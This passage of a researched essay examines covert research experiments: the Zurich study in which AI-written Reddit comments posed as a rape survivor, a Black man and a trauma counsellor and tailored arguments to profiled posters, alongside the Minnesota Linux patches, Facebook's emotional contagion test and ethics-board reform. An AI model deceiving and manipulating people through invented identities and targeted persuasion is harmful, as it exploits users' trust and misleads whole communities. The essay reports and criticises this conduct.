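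*How Far Did They Go?*, a later analysis of 1,532 of the comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release, found a first-person claim to some identity in about 43% of them, an appeal to personal experience in about 65%, and a claim to formal credentials in only 4%. In earlier studies of the same forum, most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority. The comparison is rough, because the human comments came from other threads and a language model did the coding. The released comments also aren't labeled with the version that wrote them, so nobody outside the team can tell whether the invented identities helped to win deltas.

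Members and moderators objected to these comments more than to anything else in the study. Personal testimony carries weight on a forum like this partly because other members can't look it up as they could a statistic. Someone who doubts a survivor's story can only call the survivor a liar, which few decent people will do. The accounts took advantage of that restraint. They also attributed invented statements to members of real groups. The supposed rape victim wrote that he was not especially traumatised, and a reader might well remember that as something a survivor had said.

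The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network that defends the right to study technology's effects on society, said the study had wronged those groups. Its statement, quoted in *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments*, also lists the people AI may have manipulated, the forum itself, and other researchers, who depend on public trust.

One moderator, posting as DuhChappers, objected that the accounts violated Reddit's ban on misleading impersonation. They had claimed to be a Black man and a survivor of sexual assault, and the moderator told Retraction Watch that those claims were "manifestly untrue" (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*).

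The researchers replied that a team member had read every comment and that none advocated harmful positions. That is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's report that one of the accounts argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The reviewer may have made allowances because human members of a debate forum sometimes defend appalling views too, but if so, the check was much looser than the researchers made it sound.

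### The researchers come forward

The researchers disclosed the study themselves. They wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, as they had planned from the start. MacGregor, a new moderator, found the message while going through the forum's backlog before his day job. The team had recruited him because it could no longer keep up with members' reports of rule-breaking. He asked the other moderators whether this sort of thing was normal.

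In the message, the researchers described what they had done and apologised for breaking the rule against AI-written comments, but argued that the subject was so important that they had to run the study anyway. They supplied their draft results and a list of accounts. MacGregor says they readily answered the moderators' questions and shared their ethics documents.

This openness made the clean-up much easier than in the Linux affair, because the moderators knew which accounts to look at. They locked the comments but at first left them up, so that members could see what they had been replying to. Reddit told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. It had evidently recognised them as fake without learning that they were part of an experiment.

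The moderators still had plenty of work to do. They decide most things by consensus, and it took them about a week and several drafts to agree on a response. They then filed a complaint with the university's ethics commission. They asked the university to:

- advise against publishing the study and do what it could to prevent publication;
- review how the study had gained approval;
- acknowledge publicly what had happened and apologise to the forum's members;
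- oversee AI experiments on people more strictly;
- require researchers to get moderators' explicit permission before any study that interacts with users.

A final request left any further remedy to the university. MacGregor cared most about the apology and publication. The findings were bound to circulate anyway, but he feared that if a prominent journal accepted the paper, other researchers would feel free to experiment on the forum. The CMV Mod Team made the same argument publicly, writing that researchers "should have a disincentive to violating communities in this way".

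DuhChappers pointed to a list of studies in which the forum had taken part, and said the moderators were happy to help researchers who asked first. The moderators objected to this study because the researchers had not asked and had manipulated members, while other researchers had only observed them. The moderators would have refused permission if the Zurich team had asked. They also noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without involving any members.

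The researchers must have expected that answer. They defended the secrecy by arguing that people who have agreed to a persuasion experiment behave differently from people who don't know anyone is trying to persuade them. They also considered the burden on the forum negligible, at 10 to 15 AI-written comments a day among some 7,000 posts. That comparison is a fair measure of the moderators' workload, but a much poorer measure of the effect on a poster who received a carefully targeted reply from an AI posing as a rape victim.

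### From a warning to withdrawal

The university answered the complaint before the affair became public. Its ethics commission had given the principal investigator a formal warning and promised to scrutinise such studies more strictly in future. It could not legally prevent publication and thought that doing so would be disproportionate, because it considered the insights important and the risks, including trauma, minimal. According to The Atlantic, the researchers refused to abandon publication or to issue the apology that the moderators wanted.

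On 26 April, more than a month after the first message, the moderators told the forum about the experiment. Members called it "violating" and "infuriating". Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, described it as "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He announced that Reddit had banned all the accounts and was sending formal legal demands to the university and the researchers. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that Reddit also increased its efforts to verify that users are human.

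By 30 April the university had confirmed that the researchers would not publish, and it maintained that they had decided this themselves. It seems far more likely that the publicity and the legal threat persuaded them, since they had refused for a month and gave way within days of the announcement. The Minnesota researchers had also withdrawn their paper only after a public ban.

The researchers later apologized more fully to the forum, saying they regretted the discomfort they had caused and promising never to use the data again. MacGregor thought the apology read as if a communications office had edited it, but he called it a big step because it gave the moderators the two things he had most wanted. He still wanted to know whether the team would really delete the data, and whether anyone could notify each member who had talked to one of the accounts. Without individual notices, the only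 debriefing most of those members received was a general announcement, which they may never have seen.

Some of the punishment came from people with no authority to impose it. One of the researchers wrote to a colleague, Giovanni Spitale, that the team was receiving dozens of death threats, and asked for secrecy for the sake of their family. Neither the moderators nor the university named the researchers. Members challenged the moderators' decision to withhold the names more than any other, but MacGregor, who had personally removed a death threat from the announcement's comments, stood by the decision.

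### How serious was it?

Amy Bruckman of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who has studied online communities for more than twenty years, called the Zurich study on Reddit the worst violation of ethics in internet research she had ever seen. Casey Fiesler, who studies ethics and online communities at the University of Colorado, compared it with Facebook's experiment on the emotional tone of news feeds and found the Reddit study far more personal. That seems right, because Facebook changed which posts people saw, whereas the Zurich accounts replied to particular people, sometimes after profiling them, and pretended to confide in them.

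There is little evidence of harm to individuals. MacGregor doubted the university's assurance that the risk of trauma was minimal, and worried especially about the account posing as a trauma counsellor. But nobody seems to have followed up with the people who replied to these accounts, so neither side can show how the comments affected them. Most of the visible distress came from members learning the truth, but that doesn't mean the study was harmless before then. The researchers had always intended to disclose the study, so members' sense of betrayal was a foreseeable result of their plan.

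The damage to the forum is hard to measure. Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job without that trust. One reader of Retraction Watch replied that the trust had always been misplaced. The reader has a point, since anyone with worse motives could have run the same accounts and would never have admitted it. MacGregor said that the researchers were right about the danger and had meant well, though he admitted that most of the other moderators disagreed with him. He regretted that members now distrusted the people who might help a forum like his cope with AI.

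*NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper on how language-technology researchers deal with the news media, partly attributes the case to a mismatch between what researchers and the people they study consider ethical. This fits MacGregor's impression that the team sincerely believed it was helping. It also fits how confidently the team offered the moderators a draft of its results and expected to publish them.

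The university said it would investigate how it assessed such projects, and Reddit made legal demands that it never publicly explained. No outcome of either appears to be public. The summary in *How Far Did They Go?*, published more than a year later, mentions the banned accounts, the removal of the draft and the formal warning, but no lawsuit or further penalty.

Anyone can still quote the withdrawn paper's 18% success rate, because Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft online after the researchers closed access to theirs. Nobody outside the team can check that figure without the underlying data.

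## Why ethics review did not stop these studies

Ethics boards looked at both the Linux and the Reddit experiments, and neither stopped the researchers. Earlier, Cornell University's board had decided it did not need to review a much larger study, in which Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. Most of these decisions were defensible under the rules the boards worked with, so more diligent boards might well have made similar decisions.

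### Facebook's emotional contagion study

Facebook's ranking system picks which posts by friends appear in each person's news feed. According to the magazine Discover, the company interfered with that choice for one week in January 2012 to study emotional contagion, the spread of moods from one person to another. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, ran the experiment and published it in June 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

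Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of emotional words. Some users then saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, and others saw fewer negative ones. Each time the feed loaded, each targeted post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Two control groups had posts left out at random. Omitted posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages. The researchers then counted emotional words in the users' own posts that week.

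*Emotional Contagion*, a section of Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, reports that people who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, while those who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. Kramer later put the difference at about one emotional word per thousand. The largest effect was a fiftieth of a standard deviation, which the researchers could detect only because they had about three million posts. They also measured words rather than moods, and someone whose friends all seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful remark without feeling any worse.

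Defenders of the study later routinely pointed to how tiny these effects were. But Kramer, Guillory and Hancock had argued in the paper that even tiny effects matter on a network of Facebook's size, where they could add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. By the same reasoning, the risk deserved an outsider's attention.

### How it got past Cornell and the journal

Hancock was a professor at Cornell, and Guillory had been a doctoral student there. The law professor James Grimmelmann collected the conflicting accounts of their role in a blog post, *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (The Laboratorium, 2014). According to Cornell, Facebook had conducted the research independently and Hancock had seen only results, not user data. Cornell's review board therefore concluded that he was not directly engaged in human research and that the university did not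 need to review the study. The board did not decide whether the experiment should have been done on Facebook's users.

The paper credits all three authors, including the two Cornell researchers, with designing the research, whereas Cornell mentioned only "initial discussions" before the analysis. Even so, the board might have reached the same conclusion. US regulators mostly ask whether an institution's own people interacted with the subjects or obtained identifiable data about them, and someone can help design an experiment without doing either.

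PNAS itself required authors to have approval from their institution's review board and to state that participants had given informed consent. Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper, was concerned about its ethics and asked the authors, who replied that Cornell's board had approved the work as a "pre-existing dataset". Fiske had chaired a review board for a decade and decided that the journal should not second-guess Cornell's. She later told Retraction Watch by email that the data presumably already existed when the authors applied to the board.

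The editor relied on Cornell's board, which relied on the fact that Facebook had collected the data. Facebook relied on its terms of use. The paper stated that users had given informed consent by agreeing to the company's data use policy. Kashmir Hill of Forbes soon discovered that Facebook had added the word "research" to that policy in May 2012, four months after the experiment. Adding it earlier would not have helped much, because a general clause in a long contract doesn't tell users what researchers will do to them or give them a way to refuse.

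### The expression of concern, and Facebook's new panel

Users learned of the experiment from the published paper. Salganik identifies two main complaints, that nobody had consented beyond accepting the terms of service and that no third party had meaningfully reviewed the study. Some critics wanted PNAS to retract the paper, according to Relias Media's *Special Report*. The journal instead published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), signed by its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma. Verma accepted that a private company had no duty to follow the Common Rule but was concerned that Facebook's data collection might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. The paper remains published, unlike those from Minnesota and Zurich, which their authors withdrew.

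British authorities opened an investigation, and the privacy organisation EPIC complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. Neither seems to have led to a penalty over the study. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, apologised for communicating "terribly" about the study, not for conducting it (AFP, *Science journal says Facebook experiment 'a concern'*, 2014).

Kramer wrote that Facebook had been improving its internal review since 2012 and would learn from the reaction. In October 2014 the company announced a panel of senior researchers and staff from its engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams. The panel would review projects on sensitive subjects such as emotions, projects on particular groups of people, and collaborations with academics. It would probably have reviewed the contagion study, which was about emotions and written with academics. But all its members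 worked for Facebook, and the company didn't promise to ask users for consent. It also didn't promise to publish the panel's decisions, so outsiders can't tell how often the panel has rejected a project.

Little of this applies to a company with no academic partners, as the dating site OkCupid shows. In July 2014 its co-founder Christian Rudder published a blog post titled *We Experiment On Human Beings!* The site had told some pairs of users that they were a 90% match when its formula rated them a 30% match. A first message between them led to a real conversation 17% of the time, compared with 10% for pairs who saw the true score. OkCupid told the users their correct scores afterwards. Rudder was unapologetic and wrote that experiments are how websites work. No university or journal took part, so nobody outside the company had occasion to ask for an ethics review, and the public knows about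 the experiment only because Rudder chose to write about it.

### Minnesota: people or a process?

The Linux study came from the University of Minnesota, and Ted Ts'o, a kernel developer, pointed out in a comment on LWN that a US National Science Foundation grant had paid for it. The Common Rule therefore applied if the study had human subjects, but the university's review board found that it had none.

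The ethics board ruled too late to prevent anything. Wu and Lu sent the patches in August 2020 without applying to it first, and they had its exemption by mid-December, when they answered their critics. The board must have ruled between those dates, after maintainers had already spent time on the patches. In its May 2021 statement, the University of Minnesota apologised for the "extra work" the project caused but didn't mention the board.

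The board's ruling seems wrong on a plain reading of the Common Rule. The maintainers were human subjects under that reading, because Wu and Lu exchanged emails with them and recorded whether each had noticed the flaw. The board could answer that this information was about the project's review process, and that any other maintainer would have served just as well. But the researchers already had 138 historical patches that showed how the process failed. The experiment added only how a few living people reacted, so it is hard to argue that it was not about them.

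On LWN, a reader posting as epa thought the fuss trivialised real abuses. epa argued that, by the critics' standard, even an honest patch would become an experiment on humans if its author later mentioned it in a paper, and that employers already send their staff fake phishing emails without asking each of them. Another reader, amacater, replied that someone senior authorises such a test and that employees have usually accepted terms of use that allow it. The kernel's maintainers had no such arrangement with the University of Minnesota. One of the four researchers who first complained to the conference, posting as rmayr, counted wasted time as a harm and objected above all to a research group deciding for itself whether its experiment was ethical.

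Ts'o thought the university had a motive to stand by the ruling, because admitting that the maintainers were human subjects would get its board in trouble and might force it to return the grant. That is speculation, but by May 2021 the university had apologised for nearly everything else and had not changed its position on the ruling.

A full review might not have stopped the experiment either. A board could have reasoned that reading a few short patches is ordinary work for a maintainer, that asking for consent first would invalidate the test, and that the researchers could explain themselves afterwards. Those are most of the conditions for waiving consent. Review would more likely have helped by making the researchers debrief the maintainers properly, with a list of the patches, before suspicion spread to the university's other work.

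Boards also depend heavily on what applicants tell them. According to the University of Minnesota's *Institutional Review Board* page, eight of its ten panels are biomedical, and together they receive more than 10,000 applications, changes and reports a year. Panel members can hardly be expected to know how kernel developers work, or what happens when those developers stop trusting an institution, unless someone explains it.

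### Zurich: advice the researchers could ignore

The Zurich team sought ethics review before running its experiment. In April 2024 it submitted a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. According to Research Live, the project comprised four studies, only one of which would put AI into online forums.

A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had called the forum study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. Since r/changemyview banned undisclosed AI comments, complying with the rules would have meant either disclosing the AI or running the study elsewhere. The researchers did neither. Search Engine Journal quotes a message in which they told the forum's moderators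 that the committee had approved the study.

The committee could not have forbidden the study. Switzerland's Human Research Act requires approval from a cantonal ethics commission for research on diseases or on the structure and function of the human body. The law requires no ethics review for other research, according to the University of Zurich's *Research involving Human Beings* page. The team would almost certainly have needed official permission to take saliva samples from the people it argued with, but it needed none to argue with them under false identities.

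Researchers in other fields go to a faculty committee mainly because a funder or publisher wants to see its opinion. Under its bylaws, the *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), the University of Zurich committee examines projects at the project leader's request and gives a positive, negative or conditionally positive opinion. The bylaws provide no way to inspect or halt a study under way. It is unclear whether the committee meant its three points as conditions. If it did, the researchers didn't have the approval they claimed, because they hadn't met those conditions.

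According to the moderators, the committee had reviewed a plan to use arguments based on people's values, but partway through the study the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The personalised arguments relied on guesses about posters' age, ethnicity and politics, drawn from their posting histories.

The team may have stayed within the committee's rules even though it did not return for another review. Zurich researchers answer a checklist of yes-or-no questions to find out whether a study needs review. Under the bylaws, they should apply again when a change means that a "no" answer is no longer clearly right. The Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences Ethics Committee's *Checklist to Self-Assess Studies Concerning Their Ethical Safety* (2022), in what appears to be an English version from that year, includes questions about whether people will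 take part without knowing it and whether researchers will deceive them. The Reddit plan must have required a "yes" to the first from the start, and probably to the second. Another question is whether researchers will ask participants to disclose sensitive information. The team could still answer "no" because it inferred such information from old posts without asking anyone. A project that begins with deception can therefore become more intrusive without triggering a new review.

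None of the three boards judged in advance what the researchers actually did to people. Cornell's board considered data that already existed, and Minnesota's considered patches the researchers had already sent. Zurich's committee saw a plan in advance, but the researchers carried out a different one.

It was also unclear who was responsible for the Reddit study when it began. The University of Zurich told Swissinfo, for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment afterwards. The university said that none of its researchers or students were involved while the experiment ran, so responsibility lay with the researchers who ran it. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning that the university's own ethics commission gave the principal investigator. The canton's data protection commissioner,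 Dominika Blonski, was concerned about the profiling of Reddit users but first had to find out whether to investigate the university or individuals.

### Costs that boards don't count

Under the Common Rule, a board weighs the risks to subjects against the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge that may result. The board may therefore credit a study for knowledge that can benefit everyone, but it counts only harm to subjects against the study. The University of Zurich's *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018) has the same imbalance. Under this policy, project leaders must compare the burdens and risks for participants with the expected gain in knowledge.

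Most of the burden of the Linux experiment fell on people whom that comparison left out. The experiment sent a handful of short patches to a few maintainers, and a board could fairly have called the burden on each of them small. Eighty-five people later helped recheck the university's contributions, and most of them had probably never seen the experimental patches. On Reddit, the people who might count as subjects were those the accounts argued with, but the forum had nearly four million members who could now wonder whether they were talking to a machine. "Community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals," the moderators wrote, as quoted in BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment*.

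In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, says that as a reviewer she would have checked that the risks were no greater than those of daily life, that no other method could answer the question, and that the knowledge justified the lack of consent. The researchers would also have had to tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst adds that researchers who work in a community need the consent of its authorities, in this case the moderators. That rule was first devised for rural communities and also applies to schools.

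That requirement would have stopped the Zurich study, since the moderators would have refused. But Hurst admitted that a reviewer might not have foreseen the AI posing as a trauma therapist, a role that would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category. Although a committee can read a questionnaire before anyone fills it in, it can read only the instructions given to a language model. The comments that caused the most anger in this study had not yet been written when the committee reviewed it.

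One could reasonably object to counting a community's loss of trust as a harm. Much of that loss comes from disclosure, so a board that counted it would make honest researchers look worse than those who never tell anyone. It would also help groups that dislike scrutiny keep researchers out, including those the public has good reason to want studied. Lost labour is easier to deal with, because a board could ask how many hours of volunteers' time a study will use, how many more it might use if something goes wrong, and who will do that work. Neither Wu and Lu nor the Zurich team seems to have had to answer such questions.

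### New rules at conferences

When the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the Linux paper, it already required authors whose work might put people at risk to disclose their review board's decision and discuss how they had treated those affected. Wu and Lu had an exemption letter, and their paper got through. After the kernel ban, the organisers concluded that the study had not followed ethical guidelines. For the 2022 conference they set up a research ethics committee of reviewers. Other reviewers can refer troubling papers to the committee, which can recommend rejecting them. This allows reviewers at the conference to disagree with a university's board.

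USENIX Security, another leading conference, went further in 2025 and required every paper to discuss its ethics. Authors can no longer skip this discussion on the grounds that their work has no human subjects, which was the reason the Linux study was exempted from ethics review.

*Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of how well the field handled ethics before that requirement. The team reviewed all 1,154 papers that the top security conferences published in 2024 and found that reporting on ethics was very uneven. Authors tended to mention a board's approval, the protection of human subjects, or having warned a company about a flaw, but they seldom weighed harms against benefits. The team also interviewed 24 researchers, some of whom had served as reviewers or on ethics committees. The interviewees wanted research to be ethical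 but differed widely in the values they applied and the decisions they reached.

This study measured what authors write, not what they do. Nobody seems to have shown that the conference rules have prevented a harmful experiment, and it would be difficult to show. Reviewers see a paper only after the experiment is over, so the rules work mainly by making researchers worry about rejection. That may be quite effective with academics, whose careers depend on publishing, but it doesn't deter a company or hobbyist with no paper to submit.

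### What Zurich changed

Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* reported that the researchers had not heeded the Zurich ethics committee's earlier recommendations. After the affair became public, the committee promised stricter review and coordination with online communities before experiments. The spring 2026 version of the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026) reflects at least part of that promise. It includes a question, absent from the 2022 version, about whether a study might conflict with the norms of a platform or group to which the participants belong. According to the notes, research can harm a group even when it respects each member's rights, and researchers will often need to work with the group's representatives.

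The new question addresses what went wrong on Reddit, but it might not have changed the outcome. According to the notes, researchers need not follow every local rule if they weigh and justify the exceptions. The Zurich team's justification was that the subject was too important to leave unstudied. The team had already ignored stricter advice from the committee, which told it in 2024 to comply fully with the platform's rules. The committee has also softened what follows from a "yes" answer. An application was "mandatory" in the 2022 English version but is only recommended in the 2026 German one. The difference may come partly from translation, but the softer wording is closer to what the committee can enforce.

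The University of Zurich's guide for applicants, *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), contains firmer rules. The committee will not register a study that has already begun, so it would have turned Wu and Lu away. Researchers who deceive people must explain the deception to them immediately after collecting the data. If they collected data covertly, they must also get each participant's written consent before using it. Under these rules, the r/changemyview researchers would have had to write to hundreds of anonymous posters and discard the data of everyone who refused or never replied. The results would have been much weaker, but participants could have decided whether their data was used.

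For group applications, which cover several related studies, the guide keeps the old rule on changes of plan. Researchers need to apply again only if an answer on the checklist changes from "no" to "yes", and they must check this themselves.

### Guidance from internet researchers

The Association of Internet Researchers, an international scholarly society, has published ethical guidelines since 2002. They consist mostly of questions for researchers to keep asking from the design of a study to its publication, because a fixed list of permitted methods would soon be out of date. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* notes that in the guidelines the association discusses how hard it is to get informed consent online and urges researchers to limit harm in the questions they ask and in how they handle data.

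This approach suits internet research better than a single approval at the start, and it might have made the Zurich team pause when it switched to personalised arguments. But the guidelines are not binding. The third edition came out in 2020, more than four years before the team posted its first comment, and the Coalition for Independent Technology Research still had to point to it after the affair.

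Retraction Watch also cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or a similar term. This suggests that many researchers who work with Reddit rarely deal with an ethics board, and may not think of one when they move from reading posts to writing them. The figure doesn't measure misconduct, because most such studies involve only reading public posts and many would have been exempt from review.

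## The case for experimenting without consent, and the alternatives

The Minnesota and Zurich researchers both said asking people first would have ruined their experiments. This is the usual defence of covert field experiments, and it is often true. Defenders also argue that hostile actors already do the same things in secret, that platforms constantly change what users see without calling it research, and that a small risk to each person is worth knowledge that everyone can use.

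### People behave differently when they know

People who know they are in a study may behave better than usual, try harder, or guess what the researcher hopes to find, a change in behavior called the Hawthorne effect. Persuasion research is especially vulnerable to it, since people who know a stranger is testing arguments on them may well resist arguments that would otherwise have worked. People who agree to take part may also differ from those who refuse.

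*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment that changed the platform TipTop for a random 1% of its users. They had accepted the possibility of such tests in the terms and conditions but didn't know they were in one. According to the paper, users' unawareness made the results less prone to bias than those of earlier work on social media algorithms, for which researchers had asked users to take part.

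Sometimes researchers can measure the Hawthorne effect instead of avoiding it. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes a study of whether fact-checking makes US state legislators more truthful. Some legislators got a letter warning them about the risks of being caught in a falsehood. Others got a letter that mentioned only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, and a third group got no letter. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the warning, and comparing the last two shows the effect of being watched. The third group presumably didn't know about the study, but the researchers did nothing to them.

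Telling people about an experiment also tends to bias its results in a known direction. If people who expect a trick are harder to fool, a study that forewarns them will understate the danger. That may be good enough when the question is whether an attack could work at all. Laboratory experiments had already given roughly the answer that the Zurich team got on Reddit, though nobody could be sure the result would hold on a real forum until someone tried it.

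### Hostile actors already do it

People who want to plant a flaw in Linux or steer a debate with fake accounts won't ask permission or publish what they did. A commenter on Retraction Watch suggested that the Zurich team might have won ethics approval by arguing that the forum was already full of equally bad manipulation.

Hostile actors are a good reason to study the problem, but their existence doesn't mean researchers have to imitate them on people who haven't agreed. Wu and Lu's analysis of old patches, for example, deceived nobody. Another reader, who moderates other sites, resented the idea that outsiders might decide a community is "so rotten our rules don't have to be respected".

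The same reader pointed to the philosopher Sissela Bok's idea that a public can agree to a type of secret without learning each instance of it, as when citizens accept that war plans stay secret. Researchers could likewise ask a forum's members whether they would tolerate deceptive posts at some unannounced time for research. The reader expected most members to refuse. Even a yes vote would leave out people who joined later and override those who voted no. Still, it would have given the Zurich team a better justification than its own opinion that the subject was important enough.

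### Platforms test their users every day

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives each user one of two versions of a product and compares the results. Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Experiments Make People Uneasy?* (2019) notes that Facebook makes daily changes to how it operates and few people complain. Each of those changes is in effect an A/B test "in which one arm is never run". On this view, it is odd to be angry at a company for testing a change on half its users but not for imposing it on everyone without learning what it does.

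Pearson Education randomly gave students at different schools versions of its software with or without encouraging messages, and was criticised when the press found out. Nobody seems to have minded the earlier software, which had no such messages. In the test, students who got no encouragement attempted more problems, so a company that added the messages on instinct might have given everyone the worse version.

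Not everyone accepts everyday testing as the standard. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) mentions a proposed US law, the DETOUR Act, that would have required online services to notify users and get their consent for behavioural experiments, including A/B tests. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* considers the risk of A/B tests usually minimal. For sensitive topics or deceptive methods, it suggests that researchers use their own site, where they can get consent or at least debrief people afterwards.

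### Do people object to experiments as such?

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) investigated this in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about someone who gave everybody policy A, gave everybody policy B, or ran an experiment to compare them. Participants then rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

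In the first study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Printing the precautions on doctors' badges scored 3.93 on average, and hanging them on posters scored 4.35. Randomly assigning patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster scored 2.74. Another 2,270 people read about seven other subjects, such as retirement plans and genetic testing, and the experiment scored lower in six of them, by an average of a little under half a standard deviation. Healthcare providers reacted much as laypeople did, and scientific education made almost no difference.

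The team also sorted the reasons participants gave in four of the studies. Of those who read about an experiment, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, and 24% objected to "experimenting" on people or using them as guinea pigs. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy complained about consent, although the people subject to the policy had no say either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that much of this could be a statistical artefact. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that randomly gives each person one of the two is unacceptable to 60%, even if nobody minds experiments. Meyer's participants had each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated how people would have rated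 whichever policy they liked less. Across seven scenarios, the average rating was 3.44 for that policy and 3.48 for the experiment, which left no aversion to experiments. They considered the other two scenarios, the hospital reminders and a comparison of drugs, flawed in design. In the reminders scenario, a director who knows of two life-saving reminders but gives each patient only one looks worse than a director who has thought of only one.

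Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then had 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored below even the policy each person liked less, and 24% of participants objected to the experiment while objecting to neither policy. The experiment was the worst option for 44% of participants, though it was the best for 37%.

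Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, reported seven replications with 5,200 people and found too little evidence of a general aversion. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* explains that the team had changed the wording in six of them, recruited in several Western countries and offered more ways to respond. Only the exact replication produced the original effect. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, objected that the other six had changed too many things at once to show which change had mattered.

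In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. They found aversion to most of the experiments they described, but not to trials of new COVID drugs or vaccines. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% of people rated the experiment below both alternatives, and 6% to 35% rated it above both.

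People's choices about experiments may also differ from their moral judgments. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked Germans about ways to get poor households to replace inefficient refrigerators, and 39% picked an experiment as the morally best option. But when 500 others made a choice that might decide how the programme treated 200 households, 72% chose to experiment. They had some reason to want the results, since they might later earn money by predicting them, and they would not be subjects of the experiment themselves.

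In Meyer's studies, people accept each of two policies but object to an experiment comparing them. This effect is probably real for some kinds of experiment and some ways of describing them, and much weaker for others. Even at its strongest, it does little to defend the Minnesota or Zurich researchers, because few people would accept a university that sent flawed patches to every maintainer, or a forum in which every poster got a reply from an AI posing as a rape victim. Dietvorst and colleagues also attribute the Facebook and OkCupid scandals to the policies themselves, since OkCupid's false match scores would have been objectionable without any experiment.

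Most of the decision-makers in these surveys also had the authority to impose either policy. A hospital director may put up posters, and Facebook runs its own news feed. But the Zurich team didn't run r/changemyview, and the moderators had banned what it wanted to do. The argument from everyday testing therefore excuses, at most, platforms that experiment on their own users.

### Small risks and public knowledge

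A maintainer who reads one bad patch loses a few minutes, and a poster who argues with a bot may lose no more. Everyone can read the resulting paper, whereas a company may keep its test results to itself, which is a serious argument against leaving persuasion research to advertisers and propagandists. Michelle Meyer told Nautilus that without experiments, practices would depend on the intuitions of whoever happened to become a chief executive or run a hospital. Meyer and colleagues also warn that public hostility to experiments may lead policymakers to run them in secret.

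Still, the few minutes don't include the time other people spend cleaning up afterwards, and a study adds to public knowledge only if its findings are published. The Minnesota and Zurich researchers both withdrew their papers. Covert studies are not a very dependable source of public knowledge if they are withdrawn once their subjects hear of them.

LWN commenter Homer512 proposed that the Minnesota researchers pay the reviewers for their time. If the burden on each person is as small as defenders say, paying them would cost little.

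### Deception, lost time or not being asked?

None of the surveys above asked forum members or open-source developers about covert experiments in their own communities. Their reactions at the time are weaker evidence, because people who didn't mind had little reason to comment.

The r/changemyview moderators objected mainly to being bypassed and to the manipulation of members, while kernel developers complained more about wasted effort. Homer512 was as annoyed by the honest but useless patches of April 2021 as by the deceptive ones, and wrote that reviewers "are not beta-testers" for a research group. Hardly anyone in either community seems to have objected to the research topic itself, and some agreed that it was important.

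These complaints call for different remedies. Asking permission addresses the complaint about not being asked, but it doesn't compensate people for their time, and payment doesn't address deception. Consent may not satisfy everyone either. Vogt and colleagues mention separate work in which substantial shares of people objected to experiments even when told the researchers would obtain consent.

### Asking the moderators and not the members

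Researchers can get permission from a community's moderators and still keep the experiment secret from everyone else. Atreja et al. (2023) did this in *AppealMod*, on r/pics, a photo forum with more than 29 million members. Its volunteer moderators spent a lot of time on banned users' appeals, many of them careless or abusive. The researchers interviewed moderators, sent the whole r/pics team a detailed proposal, revised the design with them and ran a three-week pilot.

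For four months in 2022, a bot randomly selected about half of the users who appealed their bans and sent them a short form about why they had been banned. Moderators saw these users' appeals only after they had completed the form. The other users went through the normal process.

| | Normal process | With the form |
|---|---:|---:|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
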